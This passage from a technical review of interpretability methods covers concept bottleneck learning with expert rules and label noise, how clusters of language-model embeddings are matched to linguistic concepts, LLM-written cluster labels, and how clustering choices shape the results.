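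With perfect clusters and a negligible ε, the most probable value would be correct for 209 of the 210 combinations of digits, even though the largest digit depends on all four patches. The exception is 0, 1, 2 and 3, for which FI-CBL would choose 5 as the largest digit. The correct value would have a probability of only 0.56 when the largest digit is 7, and below 0.5 when it is 6 or less, so a threshold of 0.5 would leave a sixth of the images without an answer.

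A likely reason the bottleneck model overtakes FI-CBL is that FI-CBL's clusters mix digits that look alike, such as fours and nines. Additional labels make the estimated likelihoods more precise but don't change the clusters, while a bottleneck model can use the labels to learn features that separate fours from nines. The multinomial formula alone cannot explain the result, because it would give nearly perfect predictions if the clusters were perfect.

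Single digits are harder for FI-CBL because each patch shows only part of the digit, and many digits share similar strokes. The counts also leave out where each patch was, so a 6 and a 9 could produce the same counts even though the loop is at the bottom of one and the top of the other. Similarly, text classifiers that only count words cannot distinguish "China sues France" from "France sues China".

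Together, the experiments are good evidence that clusters formed without labels can carry usable information about digits and facial features. The size of FI-CBL's lead over the bottleneck model is weaker evidence of how much information they carry, since a neural network trained on very few images can be a poor predictor. Comparing predictions with the base rates is a more direct test of that amount.

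### Adding expert rules

Doctors often know relations between concepts that a small data set does not show reliably. FI-CBL lets an expert state such a relation as a logical rule, then changes the base rates and likelihoods to fit it. The example for the lung data is "if the contour is grainy, then the diagnosis is malignant", which rules out a grainy contour with a benign diagnosis and allows every other combination.

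Counting is enough to find the new base rate. Two of the ten images are benign and grainy, so they break the rule. Of the eight that obey it, six are malignant, which gives 6/8 = 0.75. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If R means that an image obeys the rule, then

p(v | R) = p(v) × p(R | v) / p(R)

All of the malignant images and half of the benign ones satisfy the rule. Among images that satisfy it, the base rate of malignant images is therefore 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75.

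Utkin and colleagues get 0.818 because their formula uses p(C = z), the share of all images with a particular combination z of concept values, where it should use p(C = z | v), the share among images with the value v. The allowed combinations that include malignant account for 0.6 of all images, and those that include benign account for 0.2. Using these numbers in place of 1 and 0.5 counts the base rate of each diagnosis twice and gives 0.6 × 0.6 / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.818.

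The paper's updated likelihoods for malignant are also wrong. No malignant image breaks the rule, so the 24 malignant patches remain in the same clusters and their likelihoods should not change. In this data set the likelihoods for benign should not change either, because smooth and grainy benign images each have six patches in K1 and two in K3. The rule changes only the base rate of Diagnosis.

For the image with counts (2, 0, 2), the correct base rate lowers the probability of benign from 0.968 to 0.938. A base rate of 0.818 with the original likelihoods would lower it to 0.910. The error would matter less for an image with more patches, where the evidence from the clusters tends to outweigh the base rate, and more for an image whose patches gave little evidence either way.

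The rule has a larger effect on the predicted contour. The remaining grainy images all have necrosis, and none of their patches is in K3. The new image has two patches in K3, which practically rules out grainy and raises the probability of smooth from 0.63 to 0.92. So a rule can improve the prediction of a concept other than the diagnosis, if it is true.

#### Rules in a neural network

Konstantinov and Utkin (2024) handle rules correctly in *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning*. In one version, a neural network estimates a probability for every combination of concept values, sets the probabilities of combinations that the rules forbid to zero, and divides the rest by their sum. Applied to the shares of lung images, this gives a probability of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for malignant. Because this version wastes computation on forbidden combinations,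 they also designed output layers that can only produce probabilities consistent with the rules.

FI-CBL has no such guarantee, even with the correct base rates, because it predicts each concept separately. The rule requires malignant to be at least as probable as grainy, but for an image of 35 background patches, FI-CBL would give a probability of 0.50 for grainy and 0.05 for malignant.

Konstantinov and Utkin tested their approach on 5,000 handwritten digits, randomly coloured white or blue. The main label was 1 for odd blue digits and even white digits, and 2 for the others. When few of the images had labels, a network given this rule predicted better than an ordinary one that treated digit, colour and main label as unrelated, but the advantage had almost vanished once half of the images had labels. The test is favourable because the main labels followed the rule exactly, whereas an expert's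 rule may have exceptions.

### Wrong labels

Utkin and colleagues also ran experiments with label noise, in which some training labels are wrong. A true rule can help by exposing impossible combinations of labels. If grainy nodules are always malignant, each of the two benign, grainy lung images has at least one wrong label. Correcting the diagnoses would make 8 of the 10 images malignant, while correcting the contours would leave the number at 6. The rule update instead in effect discards both images, so 6 of the remaining 8 are malignant.

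Patches from these two images are distributed across the clusters exactly like those from smooth benign images, and none is in K2, which contains a quarter of the patches from malignant, grainy images. This suggests that the contour labels are wrong and the nodules are benign, though two images are too few to be sure. It's also possible that the labels are correct and the rule has exceptions, in which case the update discards good data.

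Random errors tend to make the likelihoods for different values more similar. If each image's diagnosis has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected number of malignant patches in K3 rises from 1 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, and the expected number of benign ones falls from 4 to 3.7. Applying the same correction to every cluster lowers the probability of benign in the published example from 0.968 to 0.93. With 30% of the diagnoses wrong, it would be 0.77. These figures use average counts, and in a set of only ten images a single error could distort the result much more.

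Noisy labels can seriously harm bottleneck models. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that corrupting 10% of the labels in CUB, a collection of bird photographs, lowered accuracy by 16.6%, and corrupting 30% lowered it by 51%. In AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, corrupting 30% lowered accuracy by only 9.4%. Errors in the concept labels alone did almost as much harm as errors in both the concept labels and the final answers. These results do not show that FI-CBL would do better on the same photographs, since its clusters might not separate the species.

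Changing the training objective of a concept bottleneck model can also reduce the harm from wrong concept labels, without any expert rule. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) randomly flipped between 10% and 40% of the concept labels. Models trained with its alternative objective consistently had the best or second-best AUC for recognising concepts.

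All of these tests and calculations concern random errors. If a doctor regularly mistook a certain kind of harmless nodule for cancer, patches showing such nodules would probably fall in the same clusters, and FI-CBL would learn to repeat the mistake. More images labelled by the same doctor would make its predictions more confident without correcting them.

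## When a cluster counts as matching a concept

Studies of language models usually describe hundreds of clusters at once, so they seldom report every concept frequency. Instead, they turn each frequency into a yes or no. A cluster K is aligned with a concept value v if

p(v | K) ≥ θ

where θ (theta) is a threshold that the analyst chooses. Dalvi and colleagues chose 90%, so a cluster of 200 word embeddings counts as a noun cluster if at least 180 of them have the tag "noun". The share of clusters that align with some value then gives a single figure for a whole layer of a model.

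Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) added a second figure, coverage, in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*. Coverage is the share of concept values with at least one aligned cluster. If 300 clusters matched "noun" and none matched any other part of speech, many clusters would be aligned but coverage would be very low. Their overall score is the average of the two figures.

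The lung data has three clusters and seven concept values, and the results depend heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold | Matches | Aligned clusters | Covered values | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | K2 malignant, K3 homogeneous | 2 of 3 | 2 of 7 | 0.48 |
| 80% | The same, and K3 benign | 2 of 3 | 3 of 7 | 0.55 |
| 75% | The same, and K1 homogeneous | 3 of 3 | 3 of 7 | 0.71 |
| 70% | The same, and K2 spicules, K2 homogeneous | 3 of 3 | 4 of 7 | 0.79 |

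At 75%, the background cluster K1 becomes a "homogeneous" cluster, although homogeneous patches are slightly rarer there than in the data as a whole. At 90%, K2 no longer matches "spicules", its most enriched value.

Coverage depends only on concept frequency, not on how much of a concept the clusters contain. K2 is enough to cover "malignant" even though it holds only 7 of the 24 malignant patches. A stricter measure would be the share of all embeddings with a given value that lie in clusters aligned with that value. At the 90% threshold, this share is 29% for malignant, 16% for homogeneous and zero for the other five values.

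"Coverage" also has other meanings in this literature. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) use it for the share of word embeddings that their clustering algorithm assigns to a cluster rather than leaving out as noise. Feldhus and Kopf use it for whether a written description includes everything that a part of a model responds to.

### Dividing by the cluster or by the concept

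*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* extended the BERT study to seven models with a method called ConceptX. Its printed formula divides the overlap between a cluster and a concept value by the number of words that have the value. This is the cluster likelihood, except that it counts distinct words instead of embeddings. In the lung data, no cluster likelihood exceeds 0.75, so this formula would give no matches at a 90% threshold.

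The formula is almost certainly a mistake. The ConceptX data contains 25,000 different words with ten occurrences each, or an average of 250 embeddings for each of 1,000 clusters. A cluster of that size could not contain 90% of the words with a given tag if more than 277 words had that tag, and English news contains thousands of nouns. Yet the paper reports that between 44% and 72% of clusters are aligned. In an example in its appendix, a cluster containing only "good" and "great" matches "adjective" because more than 90% of the cluster's words are adjectives, so the divisor there is the cluster's size instead. Hawasly and colleagues print the formula with that divisor, as does *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, which introduces CoCoA, a method for models of program code.

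The studies also differ in what they count. Dalvi and colleagues count every occurrence of a word, while the ConceptX formula counts each different word once. Suppose a cluster contains nine verbs that occur ten times each and ten nouns that occur once each. Verbs make up 90% of the occurrences, which passes the threshold, but only 9 of the 19 different words, or 47%.

### Results from BERT to newer models

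#### BERT's last layer

Dalvi and colleagues took about 210,000 word occurrences from news articles and sorted their embeddings into 1,000 clusters. They left out grammatical words such as "the" and "of", and words that occurred only once or more than ten times. The table gives the number of clusters in the last layer that matched a value of each concept.

| Concept | Aligned clusters |
|---|---|
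| Part of speech | 297 |
| Use of capital letters | 229 |
| Semantic tag, such as "role" or "colour" | 96 |
| CCG supertag, a detailed label for how a word combines with its neighbours | 87 |
| Place in a phrase | 63 |
| WordNet category | 39 |
| First word of a sentence | 35 |
| Shared sequence of letters | 20 |
| LIWC psychological category | 15 |
| Suffix | 5 |

Merging the parts of speech into nine broad classes raised the share of clusters that matched a part of speech from 30% to 50%.

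Three annotators also examined 279 randomly chosen clusters, with example sentences for the words, and their final judgment was that 243 (87%) were meaningful. So a cluster can make sense to people without matching a ready-made tag. BERT also had one cluster of decimal numbers used as percentages and another of decimal numbers used for sums of money, but both matched the tag "cardinal number", which misses the difference. The annotators used 174 labels for the 279 clusters, and 152 of these labels concerned meaning.

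Dalvi and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 for the first question, where 0 means people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. The raw agreement was 92%, but with so many answers of "yes", chance alone would produce about 79%. The figure measures each annotator's agreement with the final answer, which the team settled after looking at the annotators' disagreements, so agreement between the annotators themselves was probably lower. Including some groups of randomly chosen words would have been a useful control, since people are good at finding a theme in almost anything.

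Clusters in the lowest layers tended to group words by shared letter sequences or dictionary meanings, while matches with grammatical tags were more common in the middle and upper layers. Clusters of sentence-opening words appeared only in the last few layers, even though BERT's input already includes each word's position.

#### Seven models

*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* counted a cluster as explained if it matched any value of any concept at a 90% threshold, then averaged the results over each model's layers. It repeated the count after merging 48 part-of-speech tags into 27 and 73 semantic tags into 15.

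| Model | Any concept | Any concept, merged tags | Part of speech | Part of speech, merged tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6% | 55.3% | 17% | 39% |
| BERT, cased | 47.2% | 61.5% | 13% | 42% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 62.9% | 18% | 43% |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4% | 63.6% | 16% | 43% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 64.0% | 17% | 42% |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0% | 77.7% | 26% | 53% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 72.4% | 81.0% | 24% | 47% |

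The two multilingual models have the most aligned clusters. The paper suggests that learning many languages makes a model learn more about grammar, and their higher part-of-speech figures support this. But a multilingual model also splits words into smaller pieces, which produces many clusters of words that share a few letters. Up to 48% of clusters matched a letter sequence, and in XLM-RoBERTa 25% matched a suffix, so a good part of the lead may come from spelling. A high figure also doesn't mean a better model, since XLNet outperforms BERT on a standard set of language tasks but has fewer aligned clusters.

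Some clusters that matched no concept were mixtures of related tags, such as the past, present and "-ing" forms of verbs with similar meanings. In cased BERT, 13% of clusters reached 90% with one part-of-speech tag, another 11% needed two and 14% needed three. Such combinations can be good descriptions, but they make the test easier to pass, because any cluster will pass if the analyst can combine enough tags.

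#### Larger data sets and Llama-2

Hawasly and colleagues raised the threshold to 95% and formed 600 clusters from up to 923,000 word occurrences. To compare clustering algorithms, they first trained BERT further on the same tags they later looked for in the clusters. These are the results for k-means in the last layer.

| Concept | Aligned clusters | Covered tags |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 68.3% | 75.5% |
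| Semantic tag | 68.0% | 67.2% |
| CCG supertag | 76.8% | 25.9% |

CCG supertags have the highest alignment and by far the lowest coverage. The collection that ConceptX used has 1,272 of them, and each cluster can match only one, because a match requires at least 95% of the cluster to have the same tag. If all 1,272 tags counted, 600 clusters could cover at most 47% of them. You can't see either the high alignment or this limit from the overall score of 0.51.

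These figures aren't comparable to the 30% for the original BERT, because the extra training pushes words with different tags apart and the clusters came from the same annotated text that the model had trained on. This setup is acceptable for comparing algorithms, but it provides little evidence of what a language model learns without the tags. Hawasly and colleagues also tested Llama-2 7B without the extra training. In layer 20, 27.5% of its clusters matched a part of speech, and these clusters covered 55.6% of the tags.

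#### Models of program code

*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* applied the same two measures to models trained on code. It divided the code into tokens, such as names, numbers and operators, and used a parser to label each token with its place in the program's syntax. The table shows how many of the 350 clusters in the last layer passed the 90% threshold. The published percentages imply a list of 72 syntactic tags.

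| Model | Aligned clusters | Covered tags | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 328 | 36 (50%) | 0.719 |
| CodeBERT, trained further to label syntax | 341 | 55 (76%) | 0.869 |
| CodeBERT, trained further to detect compilation errors | 306 | 25 (35%) | 0.611 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 274 | 20 (28%) | 0.530 |
| UniXcoder | 96 | 5 (7%) | 0.172 |

For the original CodeBERT, 328 of 350 clusters (0.937) are aligned and coverage is 0.5, which gives an average of 0.719. On average, nine clusters match each covered tag, but half of the tags have no matching cluster. The aligned share alone could therefore make CodeBERT's clusters seem to capture almost all of the language's syntax.

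Changing the threshold makes little difference for CodeBERT. At 85%, 332 of its clusters pass, and at 95%, 314 do, covering the same 36 tags. Most of its clusters must therefore be almost pure. After further training to label syntax, 343 of UniXcoder's clusters were aligned, covering 48 tags. Its original embeddings may have contained much of this information without being grouped by it, so its low figures do not show that it lacks information about syntax.

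### What the threshold rewards

Alignment depends only on concept frequency, so it has the same bias towards common values. If nouns make up 80% of the data, a random group of 20 words has a 21% chance of being at least 90% nouns. The chance falls to 0.4% if nouns make up 60% of the data, and to about 5 in a million if they make up 40%. Very small clusters are more likely to pass by chance. Two random words are both nouns 16% of the time when 40% of words are nouns, which is why Hawasly and colleagues ignore clusters with five or fewer different words.

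Chance is therefore a poor explanation for BERT's results. Nouns, including names, may well make up more than half of the words that Dalvi and colleagues kept, but random groups of reasonable size would still rarely reach 90%. BERT's clusters do tend to separate parts of speech. However, the figure of 50% does not show how widely the matches are spread across the nine classes, since a model whose clusters separated only nouns from everything else could score just as well. To get a proper baseline, the analyst could shuffle the tags at random among the different words, keep the clusters unchanged, and count how many clusters pass for each tag. All occurrences of a word should stay together in the shuffle, for the same reason that the patches of one image should.

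#### Coarser tags

Merging tags can raise the share of aligned clusters but never lower it. The frequency of the merged tag in a cluster is the sum of the frequencies of its parts, so every cluster that met the threshold before still meets it. In the lung data, K3 is 40% smooth and 40% grainy, so it matches no contour at a threshold of 80%. It would match if an analyst merged the two tags into "no spicules". Merging every tag into "word" would align all the clusters, but the tag would not distinguish one cluster from another.

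Dalvi and colleagues conclude from the rise to 50% that BERT has learned broad parts of speech but doesn't strictly follow the finer ones. This is plausible, because a cluster that mixes verb forms is easier to understand than one that mixes verbs with numbers. They could test it by merging the tags at random into nine classes of similar sizes. A much smaller rise would mean that the clusters match the linguists' classes in particular.

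#### Several matches for one cluster

Many clusters match several concepts, so the 886 matches for the ten concepts in BERT's last layer do not mean that 88.6% of the clusters matched something. In the ConceptX study, more than 98% of the clusters that matched capitalisation consisted of names, so most of them could also match "proper noun". One hand-labelled cluster in BERT contained proper nouns that were names of cities, written in capitals, at the start of a sentence. These are probably the datelines that open news reports. Any of these four properties, or their combination, could explain why the embeddings are close together, and a frequency above 90% for each is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

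An analyst could separate them by finding words that have only some of the properties. If city names in ordinary sentences lie in other clusters, "city" is too broad a description. If the cluster also contains other capitalised words from the start of a sentence, "city" is too narrow.

#### Tags supplied by BERT

Taggers built on BERT assigned most of the grammatical and semantic tags in the first two studies. They had F-measures between 94.9% and 96.9% on text annotated by people. Random mistakes at this rate would slightly lower the number of matches, since a perfectly pure cluster would appear only about 95% to 97% pure.

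Tagging mistakes that follow BERT's own embeddings would instead make a cluster look purer than it is. Suppose BERT gives certain nouns embeddings close to those of verbs. The clustering algorithm may then put them in a verb cluster, and the tagger may wrongly tag them as verbs for the same reason.

The comparison of seven models suggests that this effect is small. All seven used tags from BERT-based taggers, yet cased BERT had the lowest share of clusters aligned with a part of speech and uncased BERT the second lowest. The tags might still inflate the share for every model if the taggers and the models all do poorly on the same words. Repeating the count on text annotated by people would show whether this happens. The code study avoids the problem because a parser assigns syntactic tags by the rules of the programming language.

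### Labels written by language models

Matching clusters to concepts by a threshold requires a list of concepts, and for many properties no list exists. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) therefore had ChatGPT label clusters of word embeddings. These labels can be finer than a fixed set of tags, for example by distinguishing clusters of adverbs of time, manner and place.

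In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, computer science students first labelled 500 clusters by hand, which was slow. The researchers then gave GPT-4o lists of tokens without the surrounding code, and it labelled a cluster of "<" signs "Opening Bracket" when the signs marked a restriction on a data type. A longer prompt with lines of code, worked examples and warnings about common confusions gave better results. The researchers reduced 1,724 labels to a list of 43. Even then, 21 clusters were labelled "Unclear Behavioral Role".

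#### The comparison with human labels

With the improved prompt, 95.8% of the labels were acceptable. GPT-4o's syntactic labels were rated better than the human ones for 38.4% of clusters, and its semantic tags were rated better for 83.2%. The judge could also answer "same", so the other 61.6% of the syntactic comparisons may include ties.

These results come from a single expert, who knew which labels GPT-4o had written because the questions named it. The prompt also asked GPT-4o for several semantic tags and a description of each cluster, and to prefer its tags, the expert had to find at least three of them "really good and better". Fuller answers have an advantage in such a comparison. The study is decent evidence that GPT-4o writes labels a programmer finds sensible, but it did not count how many tokens inside and outside each cluster fit the label.

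#### The user study

A second test measured whether clusters help people understand individual predictions. CodeBERT had been trained to recognise the programming language of a piece of code. For each prediction, a technique called integrated gradients identified the token that had contributed most. A separate classifier then assigned the token to a cluster. Three researchers saw the code, the token, the words in the cluster and an explanation written by a language model.

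The annotators judged that the token alone indicated the language in 24.3% of cases. In a further 37.0%, the token was not enough but the cluster helped. For example, a "<" sign could be a comparison in many languages, but its cluster might show that it is part of PHP's opening tag. Overall, the cluster helped in 48.6% of cases. Agreement between the annotators was moderate, with kappas of 0.58 and 0.53.

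The written explanation may have influenced the annotators' answers. The prompt told the language model which programming language the code was in and asked whether the cluster helped to predict it, so the annotators saw an argument along with the cluster. Giving some of them an explanation of a randomly chosen cluster would have shown how persuasive such arguments are by themselves. The first question also asked whether the token indicated the language of the code, which a programmer can answer without knowing about CodeBERT.

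#### Newer language models

Specht and colleagues used a language model to name clusters in recent models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and to classify each cluster's concept as syntactic, semantic or mixed. In Llama, 45.1% of the concepts were syntactic and 45.7% semantic, compared with 53.2% and 39.8% in Qwen. Mixed concepts became more common in the later layers of both models.

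These percentages cover only the word embeddings that belonged to a cluster, a median of 45% across all the models studied. That share fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. The percentages also depend on how the labelling model separates syntax from meaning. For example, a cluster of past-tense verbs of movement could reasonably go in any of the three classes.

### Counting a written label inside and outside the cluster

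A label written from a cluster's members is a guess about what they have in common, and it can fit all of them and still be wrong. Dalvi and colleagues found a BERT cluster containing "Moms", "Granny", "Aunt", "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". They labelled it as feminine roles and concluded that BERT associates housekeepers with women, even in sentences that do not mention the person's sex. But "people who look after a home or children" fits the same words. Since both labels fit every member, we could choose between them only by looking at words outside the cluster. The first label is better if "actress" and "queen" are close by and "butler" and "Dad" are far away, while the reverse would favour the second.

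Feldhus and Kopf note that language models often write descriptions that are too broad, and that the descriptions vary with the prompt and the model. Asking people whether a label suits a cluster's members does not reveal whether the label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues show, for single units of a network, that this common test estimates only how often the concept appears in the examples being judged.

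A better test is to draw random samples of words from inside and outside the cluster, mix them, and ask a judge who does not know which is which whether the label fits each word, yes or no. Suppose the label fits 45 of 50 words from the cluster. It is informative if it fits only 1 of 50 words from outside, but if it fits 40 of them, it barely distinguishes the cluster from other words.

The cluster can still contain only a small share of the embeddings that fit its label. Suppose it contains one in every 1,000 embeddings, and the label's true rates are 90% inside the cluster and 2% outside. The base rate is then 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02 = 2.1%, and enrichment is 43. But the cluster holds only 0.0009/0.0209, or about 4%, of the embeddings that fit the label. Because the cluster is so small, most examples of even a rare property are outside it. Estimating a rate as low as 2% also requires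 sampling many more than 50 embeddings from outside the cluster.

The sample should exclude the words that the language model was given to write the label. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using separate data to write and test a description, because otherwise the description can fit accidental features of the examples. It also helps to include words outside the cluster that are hard to distinguish from its members, such as words from neighbouring clusters. Even a loose label such as "sports teams" distinguishes a cluster of ice hockey teams from random words, but it doesn't distinguish them from football clubs.

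Researchers already use tests of this kind for neurons and for the features of sparse autoencoders. Some of the methods that Feldhus and Kopf survey compare how strongly a feature responds to texts that match its description with how strongly it responds to random texts or deliberate distractors, and may report the result as an AUC. In a method called detection, a language model uses the description to predict which texts in a set would activate the feature. The same tests would work for clusters, with membership in place of activation.

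In one early study in the survey, GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. A language model then used each description to predict the neuron's activity, and only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so clusters may be easier to describe. The model making the predictions may also have caused some of the low scores. If a language model judges the labels, an analyst can check its judgments by having people answer the same questions for a few of the clusters. It is better for the judge to be a different model from the one that wrote the labels, because the two are then less likely to share a mistake.

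## How the choice of clustering changes the description

In the lung data, K2 is 100% malignant and K3 is 20% malignant. If the analyst had asked for two clusters instead of three, the algorithm might have merged K2 with K3. The merged cluster would have 12 patches, 8 of them malignant (67%). That is close to the base rate of 60%, so a nearly uninformative description would have replaced two informative ones.

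### Merging and splitting

The frequency in a merged cluster is the average of the frequencies in its parts, weighted by their sizes:

p(v | A and B merged) = [n(A) × p(v | A) + n(B) × p(v | B)] / [n(A) + n(B)]

Each product in the numerator is the number of members with the value v. For malignant patches in K2 and K3, the formula gives (7 × 1 + 5 × 0.2)/12 = 8/12. The result always lies between the two original frequencies. Merging K2 and K3 would also reduce the mutual information between the clusters and Diagnosis from 0.19 bits to 0.006 bits. At a 90% threshold, K2 and K3 each match one concept value, but after the merger no cluster would match any.

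A description that fits two clusters still fits after they are merged. Dalvi and colleagues asked annotators whether clusters of BERT's embeddings still made sense when combined with their siblings, the clusters that the algorithm would join them to next. The annotators said yes for 142 of 187 clusters (76%). For example, a cluster of American rock bands and a cluster of British rock bands combine into a cluster of rock bands. BERT's clusters of percentages and of sums of money are also siblings, and merging them would leave the frequency of "cardinal number" unchanged but hide the difference between percentages and sums of money.

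Splitting has the opposite effect. A concept's frequency in the original cluster is an average of its frequencies in the parts, so at least one part must have a frequency as high or higher. If every cluster had a single member, every frequency would be 0 or 100%, but pure clusters appear by chance long before that point. K1 holds 16 malignant and 12 benign patches of background. Splitting it at random into 14 pairs would produce, on average, 4.4 entirely malignant pairs and 2.4 entirely benign ones, so about half of the pairs would be described as 100% malignant or 100% benign by chance alone.

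### Choosing the number of clusters

There is no agreed way to choose the number of clusters, k. The elbow method is to plot the sum of squared distances between points and their cluster centres against k and look for a bend. Extra centres should reduce the sum quickly while they separate real groups, and slowly once they only split those groups.

Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, argues that researchers should abandon the elbow method because the sum of squared distances falls in much the same way when the data has no groups. For points spread evenly over a square, the sum is roughly proportional to 1/k, so it falls from 100% with one cluster to 50%, 33%, 25% and 20% with two, three, four and five. This curve also seems to bend at three or four clusters, and the location of the bend depends on how the analyst scales the axes. For evenly spread data, one formula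 for locating the bend gave 4 clusters when Schubert tried values of k up to 10, and 6 when he tried values up to 25.

The silhouette method measures how well each point fits its cluster. Let a be the point's average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The analyst averages s over all points and picks the k with the highest average. For example, the points (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 1) are the corners of a rectangle. If the clusters are the left and right pairs, a is 1, b is 3.08 and s is 0.68. If they are the bottom and top pairs, a is 3, b is 2.08 and s is −0.31. The left and right pairs therefore score higher, as they should.

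The silhouette needs at least two clusters, so it can't show that the data form a single group. In Schubert's tests, it gave 4 clusters for evenly spread points and 3 for points from one normal distribution. A corrected version of the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra centre, gave the right number for all five of his data sets. But those were toy examples with round groups or no groups, and embeddings may be less tidy.

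*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* found that two popular methods for choosing the number of clusters, the elbow and the silhouette, failed on language models. The elbow curve kept falling without a bend, which favoured a large number of clusters with fewer than five words. Clusters that small pass a 90% threshold easily, and the paper calls the resulting alignment scores "high but wrong". The silhouette was highest at 10 clusters, with an average of 25,000 embeddings in each. The paper then tried values from 200 to 1,600 and settled on 1,000 as a compromise. With 600 clusters, each concept rose and fell across the layers in much the same way. This supports the trends, but it doesn't show that the overall share of aligned clusters would be the same.

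Choosing the number of clusters by silhouette can also produce too many. *MuseScorer* (2025) groups written ideas to judge how original each one is. For about 1,141 ideas per task, the silhouette led to 588 groups with hierarchical merging and 831 with k-means, so the average group held fewer than two ideas. Human judges formed significantly fewer groups.

#### A distance threshold instead of a number

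With hierarchical merging, an analyst can set a maximum distance for mergers and accept however many clusters remain. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, published in September 2026, did this for GR00T N1.5, a robot-control model from NVIDIA. The researchers collected 24,000 embeddings from 24 tasks. In the basic version, they clustered each layer's embeddings unchanged. They also tried reducing the embeddings to 100 coordinates, and clustering the model's vision and language embeddings after weighting them by each action decoder layer's attention to them. The table gives averages over layers and processing steps.

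| Version | Clusters | Embeddings per cluster | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 15,704 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| Weighted | 3,835 | 6 | 0.14 |
| Reduced to 100 coordinates | 26 | 930 | 0.13 |
| Weighted and reduced | 7 | 3,400 | 0.16 |

The number of clusters varies by a factor of about 2,000 across the versions, but every silhouette score is close to zero, so no version separates the embeddings well. The paper presents the weighted version as an improvement because its silhouette score is 62% higher than the basic version's. But the two versions cluster different vectors, so the higher score does not mean that the weighted version gives a better description of the vectors used in the basic one.

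The cluster names helped little in choosing between the versions. A vision-language model named each cluster from the five members nearest its centre. In the two versions that were not reduced to 100 coordinates, it named only the ten largest clusters. Another model, CLIP, scored how well each name fitted the members' video frames, and the average scores for the five layers reported ranged only from 0.21 to 0.23. The paper urges caution about these scores because nearly all of the videos show a robot picking up objects and putting them in a container, so almost any name that mentions this would fit almost any cluster.

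The distance threshold also had to change from layer to layer. In the basic version it was 9 for the vision-language part of the model and between 85 and 110 for the layers of the action decoder. In their October 2026 study of language models, Specht and colleagues instead used identical settings for every layer so that tuning could not create differences between layers. But fixed settings may suit some layers better than others, which can also create differences between them.

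### The algorithm, the distance and the data

Hawasly and colleagues compared Ward's method with k-means on the same word embeddings from their further-trained BERT models, again using 600 clusters and a 95% threshold.

| Tags | Aligned, Ward | Aligned, k-means | Covered, Ward | Covered, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 47.8% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Semantic | 46.8% | 58.8% | 50.7% | 59.7% |
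| CCG supertag | 67.2% | 70.5% | 22.6% | 23.6% |

Changing the algorithm moved the part-of-speech figure by 12 percentage points, whereas the five single-language models in the earlier seven-model study differed from each other by at most 5. A comparison of two models therefore means little unless the same algorithm produced both sets of clusters.

K-means tends to form clusters of similar size. In the study by Hawasly and colleagues, the median k-means cluster had 319 words, so a tag needed at least 304 occurrences to cover 95% of a cluster that size. A rarer tag could match only a smaller cluster. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) found that this tendency toward similar sizes suits language badly, because a few words are very common and most are rare. In three languages, hierarchical merging and a graph-based method recovered the different words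 better than k-means.

This result seems to contradict the table because the two studies score clusters differently. In the first, k-means can divide a common part of speech among 50 clusters and have all 50 count as aligned, while in the second, dividing a common word among 50 clusters counts as failing to recover it. An analyst who wants one cluster per concept should probably give more weight to the second study.

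#### Clusters that are not round

K-means always draws straight boundaries between clusters, so it would cut a ring-shaped group into pieces or mix it with whatever lies inside the ring. Specht and colleagues used an algorithm that can follow curved shapes. They first reduced each embedding to 50 coordinates with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbours together, and then searched for dense regions of at least 50 embeddings separated by sparser regions.

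The drawback of this flexibility is that more than half of the embeddings typically belong to no cluster. A frequency of 90% for "noun" then describes only the words that were easy to group, and should be compared with the base rate among those words. The clusters were also only moderately distinct. Their median score was 0.27, versus about 0.5 for image models, on a scale from −1 to 1 that compares the density inside clusters with the density between them.

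#### Which distance

The usual Euclidean distance depends on both the length and the direction of the embeddings, while cosine similarity depends only on direction. The point (1, 0) is closer to (0, 1) than to (5, 0) by Euclidean distance, even though (1, 0) and (5, 0) have the same direction. The two measures agree if the analyst first scales every embedding to length 1, because the squared distance is then 2 − 2 × the cosine similarity. Specht and colleagues scaled their embeddings this way before using UMAP, and Kłopotek, Wierzchoń and colleagues (2025) did the same scaling with documents in *Explainable Graph Spectral Clustering For Text Embeddings*. The choice of embedding also mattered for tweets, where word-count vectors gave better clusters than learned GloVe embeddings, and the GloVe embeddings trained on Twitter gave the worst.

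#### Frequent words

Dalvi and colleagues removed grammatical words before clustering. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) kept them and used k-means to sort the vocabulary of a text-generating model into 16 clusters. The largest cluster, led by "the", "of" and "in", accounted for 16.5% of the text. The next, led by "to", "that" and "is", accounted for 13.0%. Two clusters of mostly punctuation and conjunctions accounted for another 14.5%.

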